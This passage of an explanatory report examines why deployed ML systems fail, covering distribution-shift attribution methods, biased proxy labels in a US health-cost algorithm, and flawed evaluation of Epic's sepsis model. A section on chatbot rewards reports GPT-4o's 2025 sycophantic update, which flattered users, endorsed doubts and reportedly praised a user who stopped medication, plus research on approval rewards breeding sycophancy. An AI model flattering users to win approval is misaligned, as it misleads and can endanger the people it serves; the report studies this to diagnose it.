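which is large only where p(x) and q(x) are both large. For the two-type example, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 1.3 = 0.308 for type A and 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.143 for type B. Dividing each by their sum makes the shared distribution 68% type A and 32% type B. DISDE then moves from training to use by way of this distribution:

| Inputs | Relation | Error rate | Rise | Term |
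|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (80/20) | Old | 8.00% | | |
| Shared (68/32) | Old | 9.76% | 1.76 | Hard cases |
| Shared (68/32) | New | 12.93% | 3.17 | Changed relation |
| In use (50/50) | New | 17.50% | 4.57 | New cases |

The hard-case term is large when difficult inputs that were already in the training data have become more common. Reweighting the old data may then be enough. If the changed-relation term is large, developers may need to collect new labels or find additional inputs. The new-case term is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training, and developers would need to collect such cases.

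To estimate the two middle error rates, developers first train a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. They then weight each case by the classifier's probability that it came from the other set, with a correction if the two sets differ in size. Cases that the classifier places correctly and with confidence therefore count for little. The weighted average loss on the training cases estimates the error with shared inputs and the old relation, and the weighted average on the deployment cases estimates it with the new relation. Developers need labelled cases from deployment, though fewer than they would need to train a new model.

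Cai and colleagues tried DISDE on models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job. They created each problem deliberately, so they knew the right answer:

| Training data and setting | Hard cases | Changed relation | New cases | Repair | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, used in Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | Add education as an input | 61% to 70% |
| People up to 25, used on all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
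| Too many people up to 25, used on all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | Reweight the old data | 69% to 80% |

The three terms are measured in percentage points of lost accuracy, with standard errors of about one point or less. In each row, DISDE correctly distinguished a change in the relation from a change in the inputs. It was less reliable for choosing a repair. In the last row, the new-case term is the largest, so the method's own reasoning would suggest collecting new data, yet reweighting worked very well. Cai and colleagues chose reweighting because the hard-case term had grown and the training data did include people of all ages. They accept that the division between the hard-case and new-case terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

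They also used DISDE to find out why a remedy for distribution shift had failed. They trained two models to classify land use on satellite images from before 2013, and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. One model had ordinary training, and the other used DANN (domain adversarial neural network), a method that makes a network describe images by features whose distribution looks the same in both periods. The ordinary model lost 7.4 points of accuracy and the DANN model lost 7.0. A changed relation between features and land use accounted for 5.29 points of the DANN model's loss, but almost none of the ordinary model's. The images covered the same places and years for both models, so whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends partly on the inputs or features used to describe the cases.

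### Shapley values and the causal graph

DISDE divides a loss in performance between two parts, the inputs and their relation to the outcome. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides it among many smaller parts, such as the distribution of age or the relation between age and vital signs. Its method estimates how much performance would change if only a given set of parts had shifted. A part's share is the change in performance when its shift is added to those before it, averaged over every possible order. The shares add up to the total change, and a part that has not shifted gets zero.

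The method requires a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, because the graph determines how to divide the data distribution into parts. Suppose age affects vital signs, and both affect the risk of death. The parts are then P(age), P(vital signs | age) and P(death | age, vital signs). If only P(age) shifts because the patients are older, their vital signs will be worse too, but the method attributes the whole loss to P(age). An analyst who ignored the graph and treated the overall distribution of vital signs as a separate part would wrongly attribute some of the loss to it.

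Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that the size of a loss does not indicate the direction of causation. A model predicts Y as φX, with φ fixed, and its loss is the squared error. In one world X causes Y, and the average of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other Y causes X, and the average of Y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. The loss rises by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both. If φ = 0.5 and the average moves from 0 to 2, the loss rises by 1 in either world. Observational data cannot in general determine the direction of causation, so the analyst has to supply the causal graph. If the graph is wrong, the method may divide the loss among several parts when only one has changed.

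Zhang and colleagues estimate performance for a given set of shifted parts by reweighting the training cases. For each shifted part, they divide the probability of the case's value in use by its probability in training, then multiply these ratios to get the case's weight. The method assumes that every value seen in use also occurred in training, because the ratio is otherwise undefined.

Researchers tested a method for attributing a model's loss of accuracy to particular changes in the data. The model predicted deaths in intensive care and was trained on data from four hospitals in the US Midwest, then applied to four in the South. The researchers had removed some older patients from the training data to create a known shift, and used only 250 Southern patients. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (coded 0 or 1), rose by 0.0366.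 The method attributed 0.0108 of the rise (29.5%) to age. When the researchers added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, its performance in the South improved by 10.8%, and the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. Retraining on the few Southern patients, alone or merged with the original data, did less well. The experiment supports the attribution to age, since the researchers had created that shift, but they had no known answer for checking the other 70%.

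Zhang and colleagues also studied models that detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals. Assuming that the image determines the pathologist's label, they attributed most of the lost accuracy to covariate shift. This agrees with earlier findings that adapting a model to a new hospital's unlabelled images improves performance on this dataset.

### Finding the affected patients and features

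A model's average accuracy can hide a serious failure in one subgroup. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model that predicts readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. The two-point difference could come from a 20-point fall among a tenth of the patients. To use their method, SHIFT, an expert first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop in performance that matter. SHIFT then tests whether covariate shift or concept shift has caused a larger drop in any subgroup of at least that size, and if so, whether a shift in a few variables would explain it. Unlike the method of Zhang and colleagues, neither SHIFT nor the method in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) needs a detailed causal graph. The 2024 method uses Shapley values to divide the contribution of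 each kind of shift among individual variables, but Singh and colleagues note that this approach generally needs large datasets. SHIFT keeps a variable on its list of possible explanations when the test fails to rule it out, so a small sample will tend to leave a longer list.

Lyu and colleagues concentrate on concept shift and look for the features behind it. Their method, SGShift, keeps the old model h fixed and fits a correction to labelled cases from the new setting:

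g(E[Y | X]) = h(X) + φ(X)·δ.

E[Y | X] is the expected outcome in the new setting, g converts it to the scale on which the model adds up its terms (log-odds, for a probability), φ(X) is the list of features, and δ is the list of corrections for those features. The fitting procedure penalises the total size of the corrections, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The features with nonzero corrections are the candidates. For example, if respiratory failure is coded as 0 or 1, a correction of −0.7 roughly halves the predicted odds for patients who have it. One version of SGShift guards against false discoveries by requiring each feature to do better than its knockoff, an artificial copy. The knockoffs preserve the features' correlations with one another but carry no information of their own about the outcome.

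Lyu and colleagues planted concept shifts in three hospital datasets and scored several methods, on the same scale as AUROC, by how well they ranked the shifted features above the others. When few features had shifted, SGShift with knockoffs scored between 0.86 and 0.99, while the best other method in each test scored between 0.76 and 0.83. When more than 60% had shifted, violating the method's assumption of few corrections, it still scored between 0.82 and 0.95. In one dataset, 100 labelled cases from the new setting were enough to find over half of the shifted features, and 500 were enough for over 85%.

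In hospital datasets with real shifts, SGShift recovered 90% of the lost performance by correcting less than a third of the features. It also recovered the loss in all 87 cases the researchers found in which a model of incomes did worse in a new US state, never correcting more than half of the features. Reweighting the hospital data for covariate shift recovered at most 15%, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that covariate or label shift alone cannot explain the losses. However, they also suspect that reweighting often failed for lack of data, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion, because a repair can fail even when the suspected cause is right.

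In another test, Lyu and colleagues trained a model on gene activity in the blood cells of Europeans with and without lupus, an immune disease. Its AUROC was 1.0 for Europeans and 0.84 for Asians. SGShift selected six genes, and earlier research had linked them to differences between the two populations. The data came from only 256 people. The researchers also note that SGShift tests for differences in prediction and is not designed to identify biological causes.

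### When developers replace the model

Developers often respond to a shift by training a new model on recent data, and the new model may do worse on the original population. A hospital that updates a model using images from another hospital's scanners still needs it to work on its own patients. In *TRACE* (2026), Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues give an upper bound on the change in error on the original data:

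|change in error| ≤ gap of old model + gap of new model + model change + shift penalty.

A model's gap is the difference between its error on its training sample and its error on the population behind that sample. Model change measures how far the two models' outputs differ on the new inputs. The shift penalty multiplies the distance between old and new inputs by the models' sensitivity to small changes in their inputs. (The version that developers can compute also includes allowances for sampling error.)

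Anjidani and colleagues considered 20 replacements, fine-tuned on sketches, for a model trained on photographs. A score based on model change and the shift penalty had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the harm each replacement did on photographs. At one threshold for what counts as harm, the score separated harmful from safe replacements perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. But a simple score based on the models' confidence reached 0.98, and 20 candidates are too few to draw strong conclusions from that difference.

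Another of their experiments shows why monitoring the shift alone is not enough. They repeatedly labeled paintings and added them to the training data, choosing paintings to reduce the measured distance between photographs and paintings. The distance nearly halved, but model change more than doubled and the change in error on photographs grew from 3.35 to 4.48.

TRACE is better suited to rejecting risky replacements than to explaining a loss. Its terms add up to an upper bound on the change, so they don't show how much each factor contributed to the change that occurred. For example, a bound of 20 points, with 15 from the shift penalty, is compatible with no change at all. The bound also assumes pure covariate shift, so it isn't guaranteed to hold if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

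### What the methods need and what they miss

DISDE, the Shapley method and SGShift all require outcomes from deployment. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains why no method can avoid this requirement in every case. The relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the distribution of the inputs stays the same, and unlabelled records cannot reveal such a change.

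Recording faults are an exception, because they can leave traces in the software's logs. Leest and colleagues reproduce each logged fault on old, labelled records and score the model with and without it. They reweight the records to match the current population, using inputs that no known fault has affected. They simulated five faults over twelve weeks of the streaming data, in which labels arrived 37 days late. In week 6, the join that supplies user profiles failed for many users, but repairing it would have improved the model's performance only a little. A fault in the payment data looked smaller but mattered more. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply, and the method did not detect it. The fall would have happened without the simulated faults, and the rate at which subscribers left nearly doubled at the same time.

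Comparing how inputs relate to outcomes in training and deployment also requires the same inputs to occur in both. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift is undefined when some inputs occur in only one setting, because one of the two relations can take any value at those inputs, and so the average difference between the relations can too. They propose pairing each training input with a nearby deployment input and comparing their outcomes. They apply this method to 180 enzyme families and conclude that large concept shifts between families explain why thousands of entrants in a public competition struggled to predict the stability of enzymes from new families.

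Chen and Xia's measure of concept shift is always defined, but it can be above zero even when the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. Suppose Y equals X everywhere, all training inputs are 0, and all deployment inputs are 1. Every training outcome of 0 can only be paired with a deployment outcome of 1, so the measured concept shift is 1 even though the relation is the same. Where the training and deployment inputs don't overlap, some of what Chen and Xia attribute to a changed relation may come from the distance between the inputs.

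A variable that nobody recorded can have the same effect even when the recorded inputs overlap completely. In the two-type example, suppose type B contains easy cases with a 10% error rate and hard ones with 40%, and the records don't distinguish them. If a third of type B cases were hard in training and two-thirds are hard in use, the error on type B rises from 20% to 30%, although the error rate for each kind stays the same. The whole loss of 9.5 points then comes from the change in the mix of cases, but the Shapley average still assigns 3.5 points to a changed relation. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) derives the general result for a linear model, in which a shift in an unrecorded variable that influences both inputs and outcomes changes which model fits best. According to *When Shift Happens* (2025), one such variable can produce covariate, label and concept shift at once.

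In the Maryland study, Cai and colleagues had left education out of the inputs, although it affects employment and people in Maryland tend to have more of it than people in West Virginia. DISDE correctly detected a change in the relation between the remaining inputs and employment, but it could not identify education as the reason. The 6.29 points could equally have come from different employers, a change in how the census recorded jobs or, in other applications, people changing the outcomes by acting on the model's predictions. SGShift has the same difficulty, because a correction to a recorded feature can make up for an unrecorded one that is correlated with it.

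The share of the loss attributed to a cause also doesn't show how much a repair will help. Age accounted for 29.5% of the loss in the intensive care study, but adding older patients closed 36.6% of the gap. In week 12 of the streaming simulation, updating the old listening records would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have missed more departures. Even the rise from 61% to 70% in Maryland is incomplete evidence that leaving out education caused the loss, since a useful new input can improve a model in both states. A developer who hadn't planted the fault would also want to check that the changed-relation term fell to about zero once the model included education.

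## Objective assumptions: labels and rewards that stand in for the goal

Developers train a system on a proxy objective, a label, loss or reward that stands in for the goal. If the proxy is poor, the system can fail even when its cases have not changed since training. Developers can seldom avoid using a proxy. Hospital databases have no field for how much help a patient needs, so developers use something that staff already record, such as the cost of care or, for sepsis, billing codes.

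Testing a model against the proxy it was trained on cannot reveal that the proxy is wrong. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company that wants to find good employees and trains a model to predict applicants' performance reviews from their CVs. The company checks the model for fairness, but only against review scores. If managers score some groups too harshly, a model that copies those scores can still pass the check.

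### Separating a wrong proxy from poor learning

A model can miss the goal because the proxy differs from it, or because the model learned the proxy badly. If the goal, the proxy and the output are all on one scale,

goal − output = (goal − proxy) + (proxy − output).

More data or a better-fitting model can shrink only the second bracket. Suppose each chronic illness costs $2,000 a year to treat in patients who can easily see a doctor, and $1,500 in patients who can't. A perfect model of cost would predict $6,000 for a patient with three illnesses and easy access, and the same for a patient with four illnesses and poor access. The second bracket is zero for both patients, but the sicker one gets no priority over the other.

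Developers can tell the two faults apart by scoring the same outputs against both the proxy and a better measure of the goal. If the outputs do well on the proxy and badly on the better measure, the proxy is wrong. If they do badly on both, the model has learned poorly or the data have shifted. The proxy is then still untested, because poor predictions of it don't reveal whether accurate ones would have served the goal. Both scores need to come from the same outputs because two different models could also differ in how well they had learned.

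The result depends on whether the measure treated as better really is better. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals use it, sets three conditions for a measure of patients' need. The measure must not be calculated from the training label or from the inputs behind that label. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use. It must also come from outside the data that feed the model.

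Wrong proxies and poor learning need different repairs, so it helps to record them separately. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, used to make roughly the same distinction by listing "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" as separate sources of risk. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a newer version groups both under failures that originate with the model, and would like OpenAI to keep them separate.

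### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm, with unusually full access to its inputs, label and scores. They linked the scores to the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

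The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The predictions looked fair when judged by cost, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%). But they failed when judged by health. Black patients with scores at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This happened because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance,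 but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work, distrust of the health system and discrimination.

A count of diagnoses is not an ideal measure of health under the conditions in *RISED*, because diagnosis codes were among the algorithm's inputs and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results are more independent of the algorithm, which used only insurance claims, and they showed the same pattern. At a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

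Obermeyer and colleagues then changed only the label. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, with the same inputs and procedure, and tested them on the remaining third. For the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, the table gives the share of each outcome they accounted for and the share of them who were Black.

| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
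|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label best, but all three predicted every outcome reasonably well, so a developer who compared them only on accuracy could have defended any of them. Changing only the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients from the first row to the last. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the original algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured record of how much care people use.

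The study's better-known and larger figure comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new label would probably achieve less, partly because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict from the previous year's claims.

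Optum, the part of UnitedHealth Group that made the algorithm, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and kept the rest of the model the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the label was the main fault, but the figure probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the new index included a prediction of health and the test also measured health, by counting chronic conditions. Blood pressure and laboratory results would have been a more independent check.

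Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) reports that Optum nevertheless called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". Optum said that the cost model was only one of many elements in selecting patients, and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The hospital's data give little reason to rely on doctors as a safeguard. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

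New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, telling it to show that the algorithm, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. The researchers offered other organisations free help with removing bias from health care algorithms. Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy but deciding which variable to use is hard. Later researchers have tried to make that choice with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that a method called AEquity could pick out the least biased of the three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

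Even a good measure of health is only a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Places should go to the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. But some patients may be too sick for an extra appointment to help.

### User approval in place of usefulness

Chatbot developers can correct a reward more easily than a hospital can correct its spending records, but they often have no independent measure, such as a blood test, to check it against. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a report that ChatGPT praised a user who described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through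 the walls.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once and that the signals' relative weights shape the result. The sycophantic update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

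OpenAI also made other changes, including to the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. It had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but such changes can fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of two changes raises the flattering answer by 0.6 points. The honest answer still scores 0.4 points higher with either change alone, but 0.2 points lower with both. Removing either change would then stop the flattery, so a developer who removed only one, such as the thumbs signal, might mistake it for the whole cause.

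OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have" contributed. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* is more definite, and attributes the sycophancy to training on the thumbs buttons alone. But Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer who said that the update originally launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. A system message, or system prompt, is a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's question. If this message contributed to the sycophancy, part of the fault lay outside the reward.

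OpenAI's fixes do not show which change made GPT-4o flatter users. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, but a prompt can suppress flattery whether or not a prompt caused it. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. This undid every change at once, so it could not show which one was responsible. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

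Evidence from other models makes the explanation about user feedback more plausible. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reviews work by Sharma and colleagues on five models from three companies, in which answers that matched a user's stated view often received higher preference ratings. Optimising for those ratings could make answers less truthful. The paper also covers a study in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer, and the models made more factual errors and affirmed more false beliefs. These studies show that a reward for approval can produce sycophancy, but they don't measure how much the thumbs signal contributed in April 2025.

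OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. A model trained to win approval should do well on a measure of approval, so the A/B test was unlikely to expose the fault.

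The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

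### How OpenAI traced the goblins

A year later, OpenAI published a much fuller diagnosis of a less harmful fault. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few creatures asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming, and the cause remained unknown.

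The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked where it occurred. At the time, ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up an internet trend. However, the Nerdy prompt itself could still have caused the concentration, or users who chose the personality might have asked more often about fantasy games.

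OpenAI next examined the rewards. It used its coding tool, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. Using the same task meant that differences in topic could not explain differences in score. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. So both the prompt and the training were encouraging the habit.

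OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets behind the 76.2%, but the smallest number that could give this percentage is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16. A reward with no tendency to favour creatures or disfavour them would still favour them in at least 16 of 21 independent datasets about 1.3% of the time. If OpenAI had searched ten such rewards for anything unusual, the chance of at least one result like this would have been about one in eight. This is less of a worry because the earlier finding about Nerdy answers had already pointed to this reward. Answers with goblins may also have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways. Replacing only the creature word in each answer and scoring it again would show whether the reward favoured the word itself.

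The reward was used only with the Nerdy prompt, so it did not yet explain why goblins also appeared without the prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and they rose by nearly the same relative proportion. For example, a tripling could take mentions from 3% to 9% of answers with the prompt and from 0.04% to 0.12% without it. The model was therefore not using creature words only when the prompt encouraged them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers. Something else in the same training could have raised both rates, but it would also have had to explain the evidence from the reward.

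The investigation found two faults. First, the reward was a poor proxy for a pleasantly playful style, and with the Nerdy prompt the model did what the reward encouraged. Second, the learned habit spread beyond its intended setting to responses without the prompt, where the reward did not apply. *the goblins are the paperclips* attributes the spread to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which are the same whichever personality a user selects. Changing them to produce more goblins in one setting can produce more in another.

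The habit could also pass into later training. Developers often use a model's own answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. If those examples include rewarded answers that mention goblins, the next round of training directly teaches the model to mention goblins, even if the original reward is gone. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal habits, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

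OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell. It also filtered creature words from the training data and removed the reward that favoured them. These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. This is further evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

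OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex that forbids the model to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request (quoted in Willison, 2026). Slashdot reports that the instructions for earlier models in the same file contained no such ban. The instruction changes what the model writes but leaves the learned tendency in place, and OpenAI published a command that removes the ban for users who want the model to mention the creatures again.

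### Evidence against blaming the objective

Every proxy differs from its goal somewhere, so after almost any failure a critic can find a difference and blame it. This is easier when the goal is vague, as it often is. If users dislike a chatbot's answers, the critic can say the reward gave too little weight to their preferences, and if users like the answers too much, the critic can say it gave too much. Blaming the reward in this way explains neither outcome, because it would fit either one.

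Researchers can test whether an objective is wrong once they have named the proxy, the better measure and the cases where the two should disagree. In the study of health costs, different results could have pointed away from the label. If the algorithm had predicted cost badly, poor learning might have explained the disparity even if the label was sound. If Black and White patients with the same score had been equally sick, there would have been no gap between cost and health for the label to explain. And if the model trained on chronic conditions had selected about 14% Black patients, as the model trained on total costs did, the researchers would have had to look for another cause, such as the inputs.

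An even spread of goblin mentions across personalities would likewise have counted against the Nerdy training as the cause, as would a reward that favoured creature words in only about half of the datasets. A rise in mentions before OpenAI introduced the reward would also have been hard to reconcile with that explanation. The timing is less certain than the other evidence, because OpenAI says the habit may have started before anyone noticed it in November.

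Critics can make a proxy look wrong by choosing a new goal after the failure. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that predicted spending can inform an insurer's prices and reserves, yet may be the wrong basis for deciding who should receive extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the programme's purpose, but they judged its cost-predicting algorithm by the stated goal of identifying patients with complex health needs. Developers who write down the goal before deployment, and name the measure they will check it against, make it harder for anyone to change the standard later.

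Reasonable measures of the same goal may also disagree. When a verdict depends on which measure of need is used, *RISED* treats this as a reason to obtain an independent measure and does not automatically stop deployment. The disagreement alone does not show that the objective is wrong.

The explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy has passed fewer tests than the other two. To test it, OpenAI could retrain the April update without the thumbs signal and measure sycophancy under the same system prompt. If the model were just as sycophantic, the thumbs signal would not have been necessary. If the sycophancy disappeared, OpenAI would still need to remove the other changes one at a time, because the signal might have caused sycophancy only in combination with them. OpenAI does not report such an experiment in its account.

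## Evaluation assumptions: whether the test measured what mattered

A model with representative data and a sound objective can still perform worse than predicted if the prediction relied on a test that measured the wrong thing, as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o did. A faulty test doesn't make the system itself worse, so a developer who responds by retraining the model may be fixing the wrong part.

| Fault in the test | Example | Check |
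|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference labels | Billing codes record sepsis in patients who never had it | Have doctors reread a sample of charts |
| Information unavailable at prediction time | The model sees an antibiotic order and "predicts" the infection the doctor is already treating | Score only the predictions made before the order |
| Unrepresentative cases | The test leaves out patients who fall ill before their first blood test | Count those patients as misses |
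| Test items seen in training | A language model has read the answers online | Write new items |
| A score unrelated to the decision | A model ranks patients well, but its alerts come too late to change their treatment | Measure what staff do differently |
| Too much noise | On 100 questions, chance alone moves a score of 80% by about 4 points, which can hide a real fall of 5 | Add more questions |

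Adding test cases reduces noise but doesn't fix any of the other faults. If the test has one of those faults, a larger test gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### The Michigan validation and Epic's objections

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first large independent test of Epic's original sepsis model. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.76 to 0.83. *External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis* (Dai and Pratte, 2021) reports that, with the alert threshold at 6 out of 100, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 843 of the stays with alerts, about one in eight, involved sepsis.

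According to Jercich, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model to the hospital, which Epic expects customers to do before using it. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

The threshold affects the number of missed cases and false alarms, but it can't explain the AUROC, which measures ranking across all thresholds. Tuning could have improved the ranking, so the objection about tuning is stronger. In the study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Epic presented them as a benefit, while the researchers stressed that they were only 7% of the sepsis cases. There was one such patient for every 38 alerts, and whether that is worth the staff's time depends on how long an alert takes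 to check and how much earlier treatment helps.

The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 could not show which assumption was wrong, because the hospital, the patients, the years, the definition of sepsis and the time of onset all differed between Epic's test and Michigan's.

### Scoring only the predictions made before doctors acted

A later comparison changed much less. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the same model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They first used every prediction up to discharge, then only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and finally only those made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting it. The signs were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in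 the blood during severe illness.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The rows differ in which predictions they count, but all use the same model, hospital, patients and definition of sepsis. A shift in the patients or a new definition therefore can't explain the differences between rows, although either might explain why Michigan's results differed from Epic's. Anyone who quotes 0.87 as evidence of early warning assumes that a prediction is useful whenever it arrives. Even quoting 0.62 assumes that doctors wait until a patient meets the sepsis criteria before they act, but in 85% of the stays with sepsis, they had already ordered a test or treatment by then.

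The comparison shows that the usual test overstated the model's value as a warning, but why the model did so badly early on is less clear. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode doctors' own suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Early predictions may also be harder because the model has less data to use. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record when doctors first acted, compared with 79 when the patients met the sepsis criteria.

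Kamran and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a simple model of their own, which used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell by 0.15, to 0.47. If the harder task lowered both models' scores by the same 0.09, the remaining loss of roughly 0.06 might come from Epic's reliance on doctors' orders.

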